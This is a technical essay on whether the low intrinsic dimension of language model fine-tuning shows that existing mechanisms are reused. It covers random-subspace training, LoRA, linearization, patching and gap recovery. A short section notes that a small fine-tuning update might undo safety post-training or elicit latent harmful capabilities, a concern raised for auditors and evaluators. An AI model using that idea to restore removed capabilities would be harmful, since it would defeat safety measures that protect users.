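# Low intrinsic dimension in language model fine-tuning: does it show that existing mechanisms are reused?

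## The measurement and the inference drawn from it

A language model is first pretrained to predict words in a large body of general text, such as web pages and books. Fine-tuning then trains it further, on far fewer examples, for a narrower task such as solving mathematics problems or judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. Both stages adjust the model's weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that determine how it turns an input into an output. They do this to reduce the loss, a single number that measures how badly the model does on the training examples.

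Adjusting only a few hundred numbers, and in some recent cases a few dozen or fewer, can produce much of the improvement that a language model gains from fine-tuning all its weights. Larger models and models with more pretraining tend to need fewer. Many researchers conclude that fine-tuning creates few new mechanisms and mostly changes how strongly, or when, the model uses those it learned in pretraining. Whether this conclusion follows depends on what the measurement counts.

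### A random slice through weight space

A model with D weights corresponds to a single point in a space of D dimensions, one coordinate per weight. Every point in the space has a loss, so the loss forms a landscape over it, and training is a walk downhill. Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, asked how many independent directions such a walk needs. They confined it to a random slice of the space:

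θ = θ₀ + Pz

Here θ₀ is the list of D starting weights. P is a matrix with D rows and d columns, and each column is a direction in weight space that the experimenter draws at random before training and then keeps fixed. The vector z holds d numbers, which start at zero and are the only values that training adjusts. Changing one of them shifts all D weights in fixed proportions, so every weight can move even though training has only d degrees of freedom. The experimenter repeats the training with larger and larger d. The measured intrinsic dimension of the task is the smallest d that reaches a set level of performance.

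Li and colleagues worked with networks that had no pretraining, so their θ₀ was random. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, used the weights of a pretrained language model as θ₀. They found that training about 200 numbers was enough for one model to reach 90% of the score that full fine-tuning achieves at recognising paraphrases. This 90% threshold is the usual standard, and researchers write d90 for the smallest random-subspace dimension that meets it. Li and colleagues chose 90% because requiring full parity made the measurement erratic. Near the ceiling, a small change in accuracy greatly changes the threshold dimension.

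A threshold of 90% of the full fine-tuning score gives credit for performance the model had before tuning. If full fine-tuning scores 85%, the threshold is 76.5%, and a model that scored 60% before tuning can reach it with only about two thirds of the improvement that full fine-tuning gives. Some later work therefore reports gap recovery, the share of the improvement from untuned to fully fine-tuned performance that a restricted update achieves.

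### Ten sums and a thousand parameters

Li and colleagues explain intrinsic dimension with a toy problem. It has 1,000 parameters in ten groups of 100, and its squared-error loss reaches zero when the first group sums to 1, the second to 2, and so on up to 10. Raising one parameter in a group and lowering another by the same amount doesn't change the loss, which leaves 99 free directions in each group. The perfect solutions therefore form a flat set of 990 dimensions inside a space of 1,000. The intrinsic dimension is the difference, 1,000 − 990 = 10, which equals the number of sums the parameters must satisfy.

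Measuring with a random slice also gives ten. Substituting θ₀ + Pz into the ten conditions gives ten linear equations, with the d entries of z as unknowns. If the coefficients are random, then with probability one the equations have no common solution when d is nine and exactly one when d is ten. Araya, Kutyniok and colleagues (2026) prove a general version in *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*. For any flat solution set, the probability that a random plane meets it jumps from zero to one when the plane's dimension reaches the number of dimensions that the set lacks. Real solution sets are rarely flat. For a bounded set, the same exact definition gives the full D however simple the task, which is one reason why practical measurements need some tolerance, such as the 90% bar.

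The intrinsic dimension in this example is ten because there are ten conditions to satisfy, and it would still be ten if each group had a million members. The parameters start as random noise, so they contain no mechanisms to reuse. A low intrinsic dimension can therefore arise without reuse.

### Four ways for an update to be small

"Small" has at least four meanings in this literature, and authors switch between them. A single 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix, which has about 16.8 million entries, shows how much these meanings differ.

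Training in a ten-dimensional random subspace adjusts only ten numbers, but the resulting update changes nearly every entry of the weight matrix. *Measuring trainable degrees of freedom in materials graph neural networks* (2026), which applies the test to networks for materials science, states that the method measures how many randomly oriented degrees of freedom training requires and does not identify a sparse subset of parameters.

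**Low rank.** The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions its output can take. In low-rank adaptation, introduced in *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021), the pretrained matrix W₀ stays frozen and training adjusts two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it, giving W₀ + BA. A rank-one update responds to only one direction of its input and changes the output along only one direction. This severely limits the change to each matrix, but it still leaves 8,192 numbers to train in the example, and a large model has hundreds of matrices. For an eight-billion-weight Llama 3 model, the total is at least three million (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026, *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*).

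Inspired by the intrinsic-dimension results, Hu and colleagues hypothesized that weight updates also have a low "intrinsic rank". Low dimension and low rank don't imply each other. For example, an update along one random direction in weight space has a single degree of freedom but almost surely has full rank. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) measures intrinsic dimension by the size of a LoRA update, so its figures and d90 measure different quantities.

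An update that changes only the diagonal of a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix alters one entry in 4,096, but it can still have full rank. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, found a similar pattern when they compared published models before and after reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own outputs. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights were effectively unchanged, but in the four models whose ranks they list, the update matrices averaged more than 99% of the maximum possible rank.

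**Few bits.** Here the measure is information. *BitDelta* (2024) compresses the difference between fine-tuned and pretrained weights to one bit per weight, plus a scale factor for each matrix. The compressed update keeps most of the fine-tuned performance, but it still changes the whole matrix and takes about 16.8 million bits in the example. Morris and colleagues trained a much smaller update of 13 numbers, which fits into 26 bytes. One can also count the bits in the training data. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) treats the loss as a code length. The better a model already predicts a label, the fewer bits it takes to send that label to someone who has the same model. "Description length" can therefore refer to the bits that specify an update or the bits that specify the labels it was trained on, in both cases for a recipient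 who already has the pretrained model.

"Intrinsic dimension" can also refer to a different quantity, the intrinsic dimension of a model's activations, which are the intermediate values it computes for particular inputs. *Less is More* (2025) measures this quantity and explicitly distinguishes it from the dimension of the parameter space.

### From few dimensions to reuse

One theory that Morris and colleagues offer for how training 13 parameters can improve a model's mathematics is that the knowledge is already in the weights and only the style of the answers has to change, perhaps towards longer ones. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, go further and make it a principle that the base model already holds the capacity for task-specific expertise. Part of the evidence that led them to this principle is the success of fine-tuning in small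 parameter spaces. They also present an adapter that adds the same vector to a layer for every input and still matches LoRA's accuracy. That result is evidence about how the update acts, so it does not depend on the argument from the number of trained parameters.

In that argument, a mechanism is a set of model components and connections that together carry out an identifiable computation. Reusing a mechanism means reweighting it, which changes how strongly or when it acts without building a new one. The argument has three premises.

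1. Fine-tuning succeeds with very few degrees of freedom.
2. Ordinary fine-tuning, with every weight free, does the same thing as the restricted version.
3. Building a new mechanism would need many degrees of freedom.
4. So fine-tuning reuses the mechanisms that are already there.

Random-subspace experiments directly test premise 1 but leave the other two open. Authors often assume premise 2 when they report the result. For instance, *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) credits Aghajanyan and colleagues with showing that fine-tuning "operates in a subspace" of low dimension. Aghajanyan and colleagues actually showed that fine-tuning still works, to the 90% standard, when an experimenter restricts it to such a subspace.

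In the ten-sum problem, ordinary gradient descent shifts all the members of a group by the same amount and ends at the solution nearest to its start. A random ten-dimensional slice contains exactly one solution, which is almost surely a different one. In a language model, two such solutions could in principle differ in how they do the task.

The inference depends most on premise 3, which has the least support. Each degree of freedom in a random subspace moves every weight in the model, so a new computation may not need many of them, even if it has many parts that must each be right. The number needed also depends on the rest of the model, and pretraining may leave a model needing only a small change to gain a new mechanism. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) proves that, in small, idealised networks, fine-tuning can add a feature that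 was absent from pretraining, keep the old features intact, and use fewer examples than learning the whole task from scratch. The theorem is about the number of examples, not trainable directions, so it doesn't refute premise 3, but it makes it hard to assume that whatever fine-tuning learns easily was already in the model.

### The rival reading

The other explanation for the same numbers is that searching a few dimensions is enough because good solutions are plentiful and close to the pretrained weights. This explanation doesn't depend on any claim about mechanisms.

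The toy problem also illustrates this if any squared error below some tolerance counts as success. The best point in a random slice of d dimensions then removes, on average, d tenths of the starting error. A start with ten times the tolerated error therefore needs about nine directions, and a start with twice the tolerated error needs about five. The better start needs fewer because it is nearer the target, and it contains no mechanism that the worse one lacks. *How Many Degrees of Freedom Do We Need to Train Deep Networks* reports the same tendency in neural networks, where the threshold dimension falls as the starting loss falls. The threshold dimension also depends on the shape of the low-loss region, the set of weight settings that perform well enough. *Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks* (Cheng, Eslamian and colleagues, 2026) describes the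 favourable case as a region that is wide in most directions and constrained in only a few.

Gan and Isola (2026) make the boldest case for the rival reading in language models in *Neural Thickets*. They added random noise to all the weights of pretrained models and counted how often this improved performance on a task. The proportion rose steadily with model size. They argue that large models are surrounded by so many task-specific solutions that guessing can replace training. In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) reproduced the gains but dispute the explanation. They added a random bias to the model's output scores instead of changing its weights, and did as well or better on most reasoning tasks. If they are right, much of the benefit came from generating varied answers and then selecting and voting among them, so it is poor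 evidence about what lies near the pretrained weights.

The two readings can both be true. Solutions may be plentiful near the pretrained weights because the model already has useful mechanisms that many different small changes would activate, which is how Gröger and colleagues explain the thickets. But solutions could also be plentiful because small changes are enough to build something new from general-purpose parts. Since d90 would be low in either case, distinguishing the two possibilities would take a comparison of the model's internal computations before and after fine-tuning.

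### What depends on the answer

Developers use post-training, the fine-tuning that follows pretraining, to make a model helpful and prevent harmful behavior. If post-training only reweights mechanisms, all the pretrained model's capabilities remain, and a small further update might bring them out again. Evaluators have a related worry about latent capabilities, which a model has but does not display. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) note in *The Elicitation Game* that people have drawn such capabilities out of models, sometimes long after release. Donoway and colleagues distinguish elicitation, which brings out a capability the model already has, from teaching, which adds one it lacks. They warn that actors with little data or computing power may be able to elicit a latent capability. According to *Bits That Count*, elicitation takes orders of magnitude less information than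 teaching to reach comparable performance.

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can recover up to half of the performance gap, and suggests that the relation between the number of trained parameters and performance might help distinguish elicitation from teaching. But inferring a latent capability from the small number of trained parameters alone would require something like premise 3.

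If fine-tuning only 13 numbers can produce a harmful capability, a misuser can easily produce it whether those numbers switch on an existing mechanism or complete a new one. The distinction matters a great deal to an auditor, because only an existing mechanism can be found in the released weights before anyone fine-tunes them.

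## What counts as reweighting an existing mechanism

Reweighting a mechanism means changing how strongly or when it acts. This definition doesn't specify a measurement, and researchers have used three different ones, which can disagree about the same update. Under the linear reading, fine-tuning is reweighting if a first-order approximation around the pretrained weights predicts how the model's output changes. Under the causal reading, the same components must do the same job before and after fine-tuning. Under the behavioural reading, a prompt must already have been able to bring out the capability before fine-tuning.

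### The linear reading: new weights on fixed features

Write f(x; θ) for the score that a model with weights θ gives to some answer on input x. If fine-tuning changes the weights by δ, the linear reading requires that

f(x; θ₀ + δ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · δ

The gradient ∇f(x; θ₀) gives, for each of the D weights, the rate at which the score for x would change if that weight alone moved. These rates depend only on the input and the pretrained weights, so they serve as fixed features of the input, and the entries of δ are their coefficients. Fine-tuning here amounts to fitting a linear model, so "reweighting" is almost literal.

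The same features determine how training on one example affects another. A gradient step on x′ moves the weights along ∇f(x′; θ₀), so the score for x changes in proportion to

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀)

This function is the neural tangent kernel. If the features stay fixed, its values for every pair of training examples, computed before training starts, determine how the scores on those examples will change.

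Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested whether language models behave this way. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a model with 125 million weights, on 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 examples per label. On 12 tasks, a classifier that used only the kernel consistently reached at least 90% of the fine-tuning score. On eight of those 12, fine-tuning also met their criteria for linear behaviour. Those criteria were lenient, and the researchers say they set the thresholds by hand. The linearized model had to recover half of the improvement from fine-tuning, and the average relative change in the kernel's entries had to stay below 2, which allows a typical entry to change by more than its own size.

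Fixed features were good enough for all 12 tasks, but ordinary fine-tuning reliably stayed with those features on only eight of them, which is the same gap as in premise 2.

The kernel also did much better with a prompt that made the task resemble pretraining. For a film review, the prompt adds "It was" and the model compares "great" with "terrible" as the next word. With a prompt, the kernel came within 3 points of fine-tuning on some tasks, but without one it fell up to 16 points behind on those same tasks. Malladi and colleagues also prove that fine-tuning becomes linear as networks become infinitely wide, if the pretrained model already solves the prompted task in that limit. Their theory therefore predicts linear fine-tuning mainly where the model needs little fine-tuning.

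Vision models soon provided a counterexample. In *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023) fine-tuned several sizes of CLIP, which links images and text, on eight tasks. They used the linear formula instead of the real network to compute the effect of each weight change δ. At every size, the formula was much less accurate on the tasks than the fine-tuned model, so the weight changes worked partly through effects that the formula leaves out.

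### How linear is fine-tuning now?

Work from 2026 suggests that the answer depends on how, and how long, one trains. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, added a penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights while training RoBERTa-base with LoRA. They measured the gap between the fine-tuned model and its linearized version by KL divergence, which is zero when two models give identical probabilities. Strengthening the penalty narrowed this gap, so the experimenter can partly choose how linear fine-tuning is. On a task of judging whether sentences are grammatical, a moderate penalty reduced the divergence from 0.21 to 0.14 and left accuracy at about 79.6%. A penalty five times as strong reduced it to 0.11, but accuracy fell to 74.6%.

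The largest contrast is between supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given answers, and reinforcement learning. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) examined published models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights. The divergence from the linearized version was between 0.04 and 0.125 for four models trained by reinforcement learning, and 12.7 and 17.9 for two models trained by supervised fine-tuning. The models with divergences of 0.04 and 17.9 both started from Qwen3-8B-Base. The kernel and the internal activations also changed much less under reinforcement learning.

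Distance may explain part of this contrast, because a first-order approximation is good for any small enough step. But changing few weights doesn't guarantee a step that small. In the supervised model with a divergence of 17.9, about 70% of the weights were unchanged.

Nguyen and colleagues also trained a model for much longer on only hard mathematics problems. The linear approximation became less accurate while the model steadily improved on problems that the base model had never solved, though it also lost the ability to solve some easier ones. This is what one would expect if fixed features suffice for familiar problems but must change for harder ones, although the timing alone doesn't show that the changes are connected.

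*Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that most individual weights move in nearly straight lines over time during reinforcement learning. For more than 70% of them, a straight line accounts for over 70% of the variation along the path. This does not establish the linear reading, because a model's output can curve sharply while its weights move in a straight line.

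Even perfectly linear fine-tuning need not reuse anything from pretraining. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) shows this for a very simple network that computes a weighted sum of its inputs but stores each coefficient as a combination of products of weights from two layers. Many sets of coefficients fit the fine-tuning data, and gradient descent selects the one with the lowest implicit penalty. In one linear regime, the penalty for a coefficient b is b²/|p|, where p is the coefficient that pretraining gave the same input. For the same b, the penalty is a hundred times smaller when p = 10 than when p = 0.1, so fine-tuning favors inputs that had large coefficients after pretraining. In another linear regime, the penalty depends only on b, so pretraining has no influence on the solution. The scale of the initial weights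 determines which regime applies. In a nonlinear regime, the network both reuses and refines features, so reuse doesn't require linearity either.

### The causal reading: the same parts doing the same job

Researchers apply the causal reading by intervening on the model. In an ablation, they disable a component and measure how much performance falls. In patching, they copy intermediate values from one model's run into another's and check whether the behaviour carries over. Patching between a base model and its fine-tuned version can show whether a component has kept its function, which comparing weights cannot show directly.

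*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) introduced this kind of patching between models and found that a circuit (a mechanism traced to particular components) for tracking objects survived fine-tuning with its function intact. The fine-tuned circuit also included extra components, as did the one in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025). Neither case would count as reweighting if the components had to stay exactly the same. It seems more sensible to compare what the components do. An extra component that performs a function the circuit already had makes the mechanism act more strongly, which is what reweighting means.

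Whether fine-tuning counts as reweighting an existing mechanism also depends on how finely the model is divided into components. If the whole model is one component, it will nearly always seem to do the same job after fine-tuning, whereas almost nothing stays the same if every weight is a separate component. Many studies use attention heads, which move information between positions in a text, but one head can do several jobs, and fine-tuning might change only one of them.

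A language model refers back to earlier text through stored values. In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) copy these values between a base model and its fine-tuned version. Copying them into the base model tests whether they are sufficient for the new behaviour, and copying them into the fine-tuned model tests whether it relies on the values they replace. Habits such as always answering in German mostly transferred to the base model, but skills such as converting text into structured records mostly didn't.

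A successful transfer shows that the base model can already use the copied values, but the step that produced them may be new. If the transfer fails, the mechanism may be new, or the fine-tuned model may simply do the relevant computation later, while it generates the answer.

### The behavioural reading: a prompt would have done it

This reading can be tested without access to the weights, but the test must limit what the prompt contains. *Eliciting Fine-Tuned Transformer Capabilities via Inference-Time Techniques* (2025) proves that a base model with unlimited computing resources and the fine-tuning dataset in its prompt can approximate the capabilities it would gain from supervised fine-tuning. In that idealised setting, every fine-tuned capability passes the test, including those the dataset taught from scratch. A useful test would allow an instruction that a person who already knew the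 task could follow, but not enough worked examples to teach the task. Donoway and colleagues try to quantify roughly this boundary between elicitation and teaching in bits.

Failure is also hard to interpret, because the prompt may be bad. Malladi and colleagues found that the pretrained model was close to chance at judging whether a sentence answers a question. They note that their prompt put "yes" or "no" after questions that often had no yes-or-no answer. With 16 examples per label, the kernel classifier still scored 60.1%, against 62.1% for fine-tuning, so the fixed features carried some information about the answer that the prompt hadn't brought out.

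If a base model never solves a problem in repeated sampling, it may lack the ability or may succeed only rarely. A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts will solve it at least once in 128 attempts with probability 1 − 0.99¹²⁸, or about 72%. If it solves the problem in only 0.5% of attempts, it is slightly more likely than not to fail all 128.

### One weight turns OR into XOR

Suppose a small network has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and two internal units. One unit computes OR, which is 1 if at least one input is 1. The other computes AND, which is 1 only if both are. The output is a weighted sum of the two units, with weight 1 on OR and weight 0 on AND, so the network outputs OR. Changing the AND weight from 0 to −1 makes the network output XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1.

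| Inputs | OR unit | AND unit | Output before: OR | Output after: OR − AND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

XOR is a different kind of function from the other two, because no single cut-off on a weighted sum of the raw inputs can compute it. The linear formula still holds exactly, and the gradient with respect to the second weight equals the AND unit's value even while that weight is zero. The "fixed features" of the linear reading therefore include connections that the network doesn't yet use.

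On the causal reading, both units compute what they did before, but the AND unit now affects the output. Disabling it after the change turns XOR back into OR, but would have had no effect before the change. On the behavioural reading, the capability is new, because the original network outputs OR for every possible input.

The change also doesn't need a carefully chosen direction. Suppose an output above one half counts as 1, and training can move the two output weights only along a random line through their starting values. Three quarters of such lines pass through a setting that computes XOR, so one degree of freedom, fixed in advance, is usually enough for a new function. Premise 3, that a new mechanism needs many degrees of freedom, fails here unless "new mechanism" excludes new combinations of old units. If it does exclude them, a model can reuse existing mechanisms and still gain capabilities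 it never had.

### A line chosen with the answer in hand

Take any two networks of the same shape, with weights θ₀ and θ₁. They might come from different training data and have no mechanism in common. The line

θ(t) = θ₀ + t(θ₁ − θ₀)

passes through both. Moving t from 0 to 1 adjusts one number and replaces the first network with the second. All three readings can reject this as reweighting, although the update is one-dimensional.

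The new network's information is in the direction θ₁ − θ₀, which has D entries and which nobody could have written down without already having the second network. Task vectors are a practical version of the same construction. A task vector τ is the difference between fine-tuned and pretrained weights, and *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026) writes a model for T tasks as

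θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + … + α_Tτ_T

with one adjustable number α per task. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues used a single shared α for eight tasks and raised one CLIP model's average accuracy from 48.4% to 71.4%. Nobody would conclude that one number was enough to learn eight tasks, because eight full fine-tuning runs had produced the vectors.

A low dimension is informative only if the experimenter chooses the subspace without knowing the answer. The random subspaces of Li and colleagues meet this condition, but drawing a thousand of them and reporting only the best would weaken the evidence, because the choice would then depend on the task. In an ordinary rank-one update, training also chooses the directions that the update reads from and writes to, so a fair count includes the numbers that specify them. Freezing those directions after training and counting only the remaining scale factor would give a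 dimension of one, but only because training had already chosen the line.

### A new connection between two old circuits

Suppose a model has one circuit that identifies which country a city is in and another that gives a country's currency when the text names the country, but the first circuit's result never reaches the second. A rank-one update could connect the two by reading from the direction the first circuit writes to and writing to the direction the second reads from. The model could then name the currency used in a given city.

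There is a good case for calling this reuse. Both circuits work as before, and disabling either one removes the new ability. The model already contained all the facts about cities and currencies, and the connection contains none of them.

The case for calling it new is that a mechanism, as defined earlier, includes connections as well as components, and the base model had no route from city to currency. An auditor could have found both circuits without learning that a small update would join them, and a model with 1,000 circuits has 999,000 ordered pairs to consider. Under that definition, I find this the stronger case and would describe the result as a new mechanism made of old parts.

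The boundary between reweighting a mechanism and building a new one is less sharp in a real network, because few weights are exactly zero and a very weak connection might grow strong. If ablating such a connection in the base model changes nothing measurable on any relevant input, the connection was not yet part of a working mechanism.

The linear reading can give different answers depending on how the second circuit responds, even when the causal story is the same. Let w be the strength of the connection, and suppose the second circuit receives the signal w and outputs max(0, w − 1), so it outputs zero until w exceeds 1. Raising w from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1, but the gradient at w = 0 is zero, so the linear formula predicts no change. If the second circuit passed on w unchanged, the formula would be exact.

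### What a count of dimensions can tell

Low dimension has its clearest connection with the linear reading. Training in a random subspace replaces each gradient ∇f with its projection Pᵀ∇f onto d random directions. Random projections approximately preserve products between vectors, so they also approximately preserve the kernel. For N training examples whose gradients have squared length at most c, Malladi and colleagues bound the probability that any kernel entry is wrong by cε or more:

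probability ≤ 4N² exp(−(ε² − ε³)d/4)

With ε = 0.5 and a 5% chance of failure, 32 examples require about 360 directions and 1,000 examples require about 580. Both figures are the same order of magnitude as the roughly 200 that Aghajanyan and colleagues measured for paraphrases, but the tolerance is loose. At ε = 0.1, the 32 examples would need about 5,000 directions.

This bound doesn't depend on the number of weights or on pretraining. It would be the same if the gradient features came from random weights, provided that training stayed linear. Pretraining affects whether the features are useful for the task, while the number of directions needed to preserve them depends on the number of examples and the tolerated error. So although linear fine-tuning can explain a low intrinsic dimension, finding one doesn't show that fine-tuning was linear, let alone that pretraining supplied the features.

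The evidence for the behavioural reading is indirect. An update of a few numbers in a subspace fixed in advance can carry only limited information, especially if each number has low precision, so most of what the task requires must come from the pretrained model. But the XOR network had all the parts it needed and still couldn't produce XOR for any input.

Counting degrees of freedom cannot settle whether fine-tuning reweighted an existing mechanism in the causal sense, because strengthening a working connection and opening a new one can each take a single degree of freedom and produce the same gain in score.

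## Fine-tuning inside random subspaces

The claim that a few hundred numbers are enough to fine-tune a language model comes from experiments that Aghajanyan and colleagues ran in 2020. They trained BERT and RoBERTa models, which have roughly 110 to 355 million weights, inside random subspaces of many sizes. They measured d90 on two tasks, MRPC and QQP. In MRPC, the model judges whether two sentences mean the same thing, and in QQP, it does this for two questions. MRPC has about 3,700 training examples, and QQP has about 363,000.

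### Spreading a few hundred numbers over 355 million weights

Storing the projection matrix P for RoBERTa-Large and 1,000 directions would take 1.42 terabytes. Aghajanyan and colleagues therefore used the Fastfood transform, which multiplies a vector by a random matrix without ever writing the matrix out:

P = HGΠHB

The factors act from right to left. B randomly flips the signs of some of the trained numbers. H mixes them, so each output is a sum of all the inputs with varying signs (two inputs a and b become a + b and a − b). Π shuffles the results, G multiplies each by a random draw from a normal distribution, and H mixes them again. Repeating this with fresh random draws covers all the weights. The number of operations grows with D log d instead of D × d. For 1,000 directions, that means about ten operations per weight instead of 1,000. A single seed reproduces all the random choices,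 so anyone who has the pretrained weights can rebuild the fine-tuned model from the seed and the d trained numbers.

The plain version of the method, Direct Intrinsic Dimension (DID), treats all layers alike. A second version, Structure-Aware Intrinsic Dimension (SAID), gives each layer i its own trained scale factor λᵢ:

θᵢ = θ₀,ᵢ + λᵢ(Pz)ᵢ

Training can then make the update stronger in the layers that matter most for the task. The scale factors count towards the d trained numbers, so a model with m layers has d − m left for z. Because λᵢ multiplies z, the weights that training can reach no longer form a flat slice of weight space. A SAID figure is therefore a fair count of trained numbers, but it isn't strictly the dimension of a random subspace.

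For each model and task, the researchers ran 100 trainings with d between 10 and 10,000 and tried four learning rates in each. They also put the classification head inside the subspace. This is the final layer, which turns the model's activations into a yes or a no, and it starts with random weights. These are the d90 figures:

| Model | MRPC, DID | MRPC, SAID | QQP, DID | QQP, SAID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
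| BERT-Base | 1,861 | 1,608 | 9,295 | 8,030 |
| BERT-Large | 2,493 | 1,037 | 1,389 | 1,200 |
| RoBERTa-Base | 1,000 | 896 | 1,389 | 896 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 322 | 207 | 774 | 774 |

The often-quoted figure of 200 is the SAID result for RoBERTa-Large on MRPC. In a plain random subspace, the same model needed 322 directions.

Some values appear more than once because all but one of the sixteen lie on a grid with steps of about 16%. For BERT-Base on both tasks and BERT-Large on QQP, the SAID value is only one step below the DID value, which is weak evidence that layer scaling helps. The drop for BERT-Large on MRPC, from 2,493 to 1,037, is much harder to attribute to the grid.

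Aghajanyan and colleagues regard these figures as crude upper bounds and think the true intrinsic dimension is probably much lower, since random directions are unlikely to be the best ones. That is surely right, but a lower figure means little if someone chooses the directions using a solution they already know.

### How much the 90% bar asks for

About 68% of the sentence pairs in MRPC are paraphrases, so a classifier that always answers "yes" scores 68%. Suppose full fine-tuning scores 90%, roughly what RoBERTa-Large achieves. A model fine-tuned in a random subspace then needs 90% of that score, or 81%, to meet the threshold. This is 13 points above the constant answer, while full fine-tuning is 22 points above it, so the restricted model can meet the threshold with only 59% of the improvement from full fine-tuning.

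In general, if full fine-tuning scores F and the constant answer scores g, a model that just reaches the bar has a gap recovery of

1 − 0.1F / (F − g)

This share shrinks quickly for weaker models. On MRPC it is 50% when F is 85% and 33% when F is 80%. Once F falls below about 75.6%, a model can clear the bar by always giving the same answer, so the measurement is meaningless. QQP is somewhat more demanding. About 63% of its pairs have different meanings and good models score about 92%, so reaching the bar requires closing 68% of the gap between those two figures.

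So training 207 numbers achieves roughly three fifths of the improvement that fine-tuning brings on MRPC, measured on examples the model hasn't seen. This is still a striking result for a model with 355 million weights. But about two fifths of the improvement is missing, which the phrase "90% of full performance" obscures. Recovering 90% of the improvement would require a score of 87.8% instead of 81%, and there is no reason to expect 207 numbers to reach it.

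Li and colleagues set the threshold relative to the score from training all parameters, partly to make the measurement less dependent on the amount of data. A small dataset usually gives a lower score, which lowers the threshold. The d90 for MRPC is therefore measured against a lower threshold than the d90 for QQP, whose dataset is about a hundred times as large. Comparing the two values doesn't show which task is harder at equal performance.

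### From half the gap to nearly all of it

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* measures gap recovery directly in more recent models. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovers up to half the gap, but recovering 95% takes thousands to tens of thousands. The same pattern holds across task formats, subject areas, model families and sizes, including reasoning models.

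Training randomly chosen parameters is a special case of training in a subspace. Each column of P contains a single 1, so each trained number changes only one parameter. A Fastfood direction changes nearly every parameter a little. Both approaches work with so few trained numbers, which suggests that success doesn't depend on spreading the update across the whole model.

An S-shaped logistic curve fits gap recovery as a function of the number of trained parameters. For example, if the curve is logistic in the logarithm of the number of parameters, with 50% recovery at 100 parameters and 95% at 10,000, then 75% recovery takes about 560 parameters, 90% about 3,100 and 99% about 130,000. The number required rises more than a thousandfold from 50% to 99% recovery, and nothing in the curve marks one point as the task's true intrinsic dimension.

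In the ten-sum problem, by contrast, exact solutions were impossible with nine directions and certain with ten. Cheng and colleagues found something closer to that in a small language model, bert-tiny, which has 4.4 million parameters. When they fine-tuned it to classify the sentiment of film reviews, they saw a sharp transition between the dimensions they tested. They kept the embeddings (the stored vectors for words and positions) fixed and trained through random maps into the other 413,314 parameters. They warn against generalising from one small model and one task to large language models.

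The paper on eliciting latent capabilities explains its curve with a simplified picture in which each trained parameter helps encode access to knowledge the model already has. A logistic curve is consistent with this picture, but also with one in which each additional parameter helps build something new, with diminishing returns. Distinguishing the two would require comparing tasks the model is known to have learned with tasks it is known not to have learned.

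### Fewer numbers after more pretraining

To see how d90 changes during pretraining, Aghajanyan and colleagues retrained RoBERTa-Base from scratch and tested it every 10,000 steps. They trained for 200,000 steps instead of the original 500,000 and used half the batch size, so their model saw about a fifth as many training sequences. At each checkpoint, they used SAID to search between 100 and 4 million dimensions for the smallest number that met the 90% threshold.

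They did this for six tasks: MRPC, QQP, two sentiment tasks (Yelp Polarity and SST-2), and two tasks that ask whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI and ANLI). On all six, the required dimension fell steadily as pretraining went on. Easier tasks needed fewer dimensions throughout pretraining. Yelp Polarity, which asks whether a review is positive or negative, needed far fewer than ANLI, a collection of examples designed to be hard for language models.

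The curves for some tasks start late because the researchers left out checkpoints where full fine-tuning couldn't beat the constant answer or SAID training was unstable. The experiment therefore provides the least information about the earliest part of pretraining.

The result is stronger than it looks because later checkpoints needed fewer numbers even though they usually had to reach a higher score. Each checkpoint's target is 90% of its own full fine-tuning score, which tends to rise during pretraining. If the MRPC score rises from 80% to 85%, the gain that the restricted model needs over always giving the same answer more than doubles, from 4 points to 8.5.

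Pretraining never involved these six tasks, so Aghajanyan and colleagues conclude that pretraining implicitly minimises the description length of the average language task. They think of the pretrained model as a compression scheme that needs fewer numbers to specify a task as the model improves.

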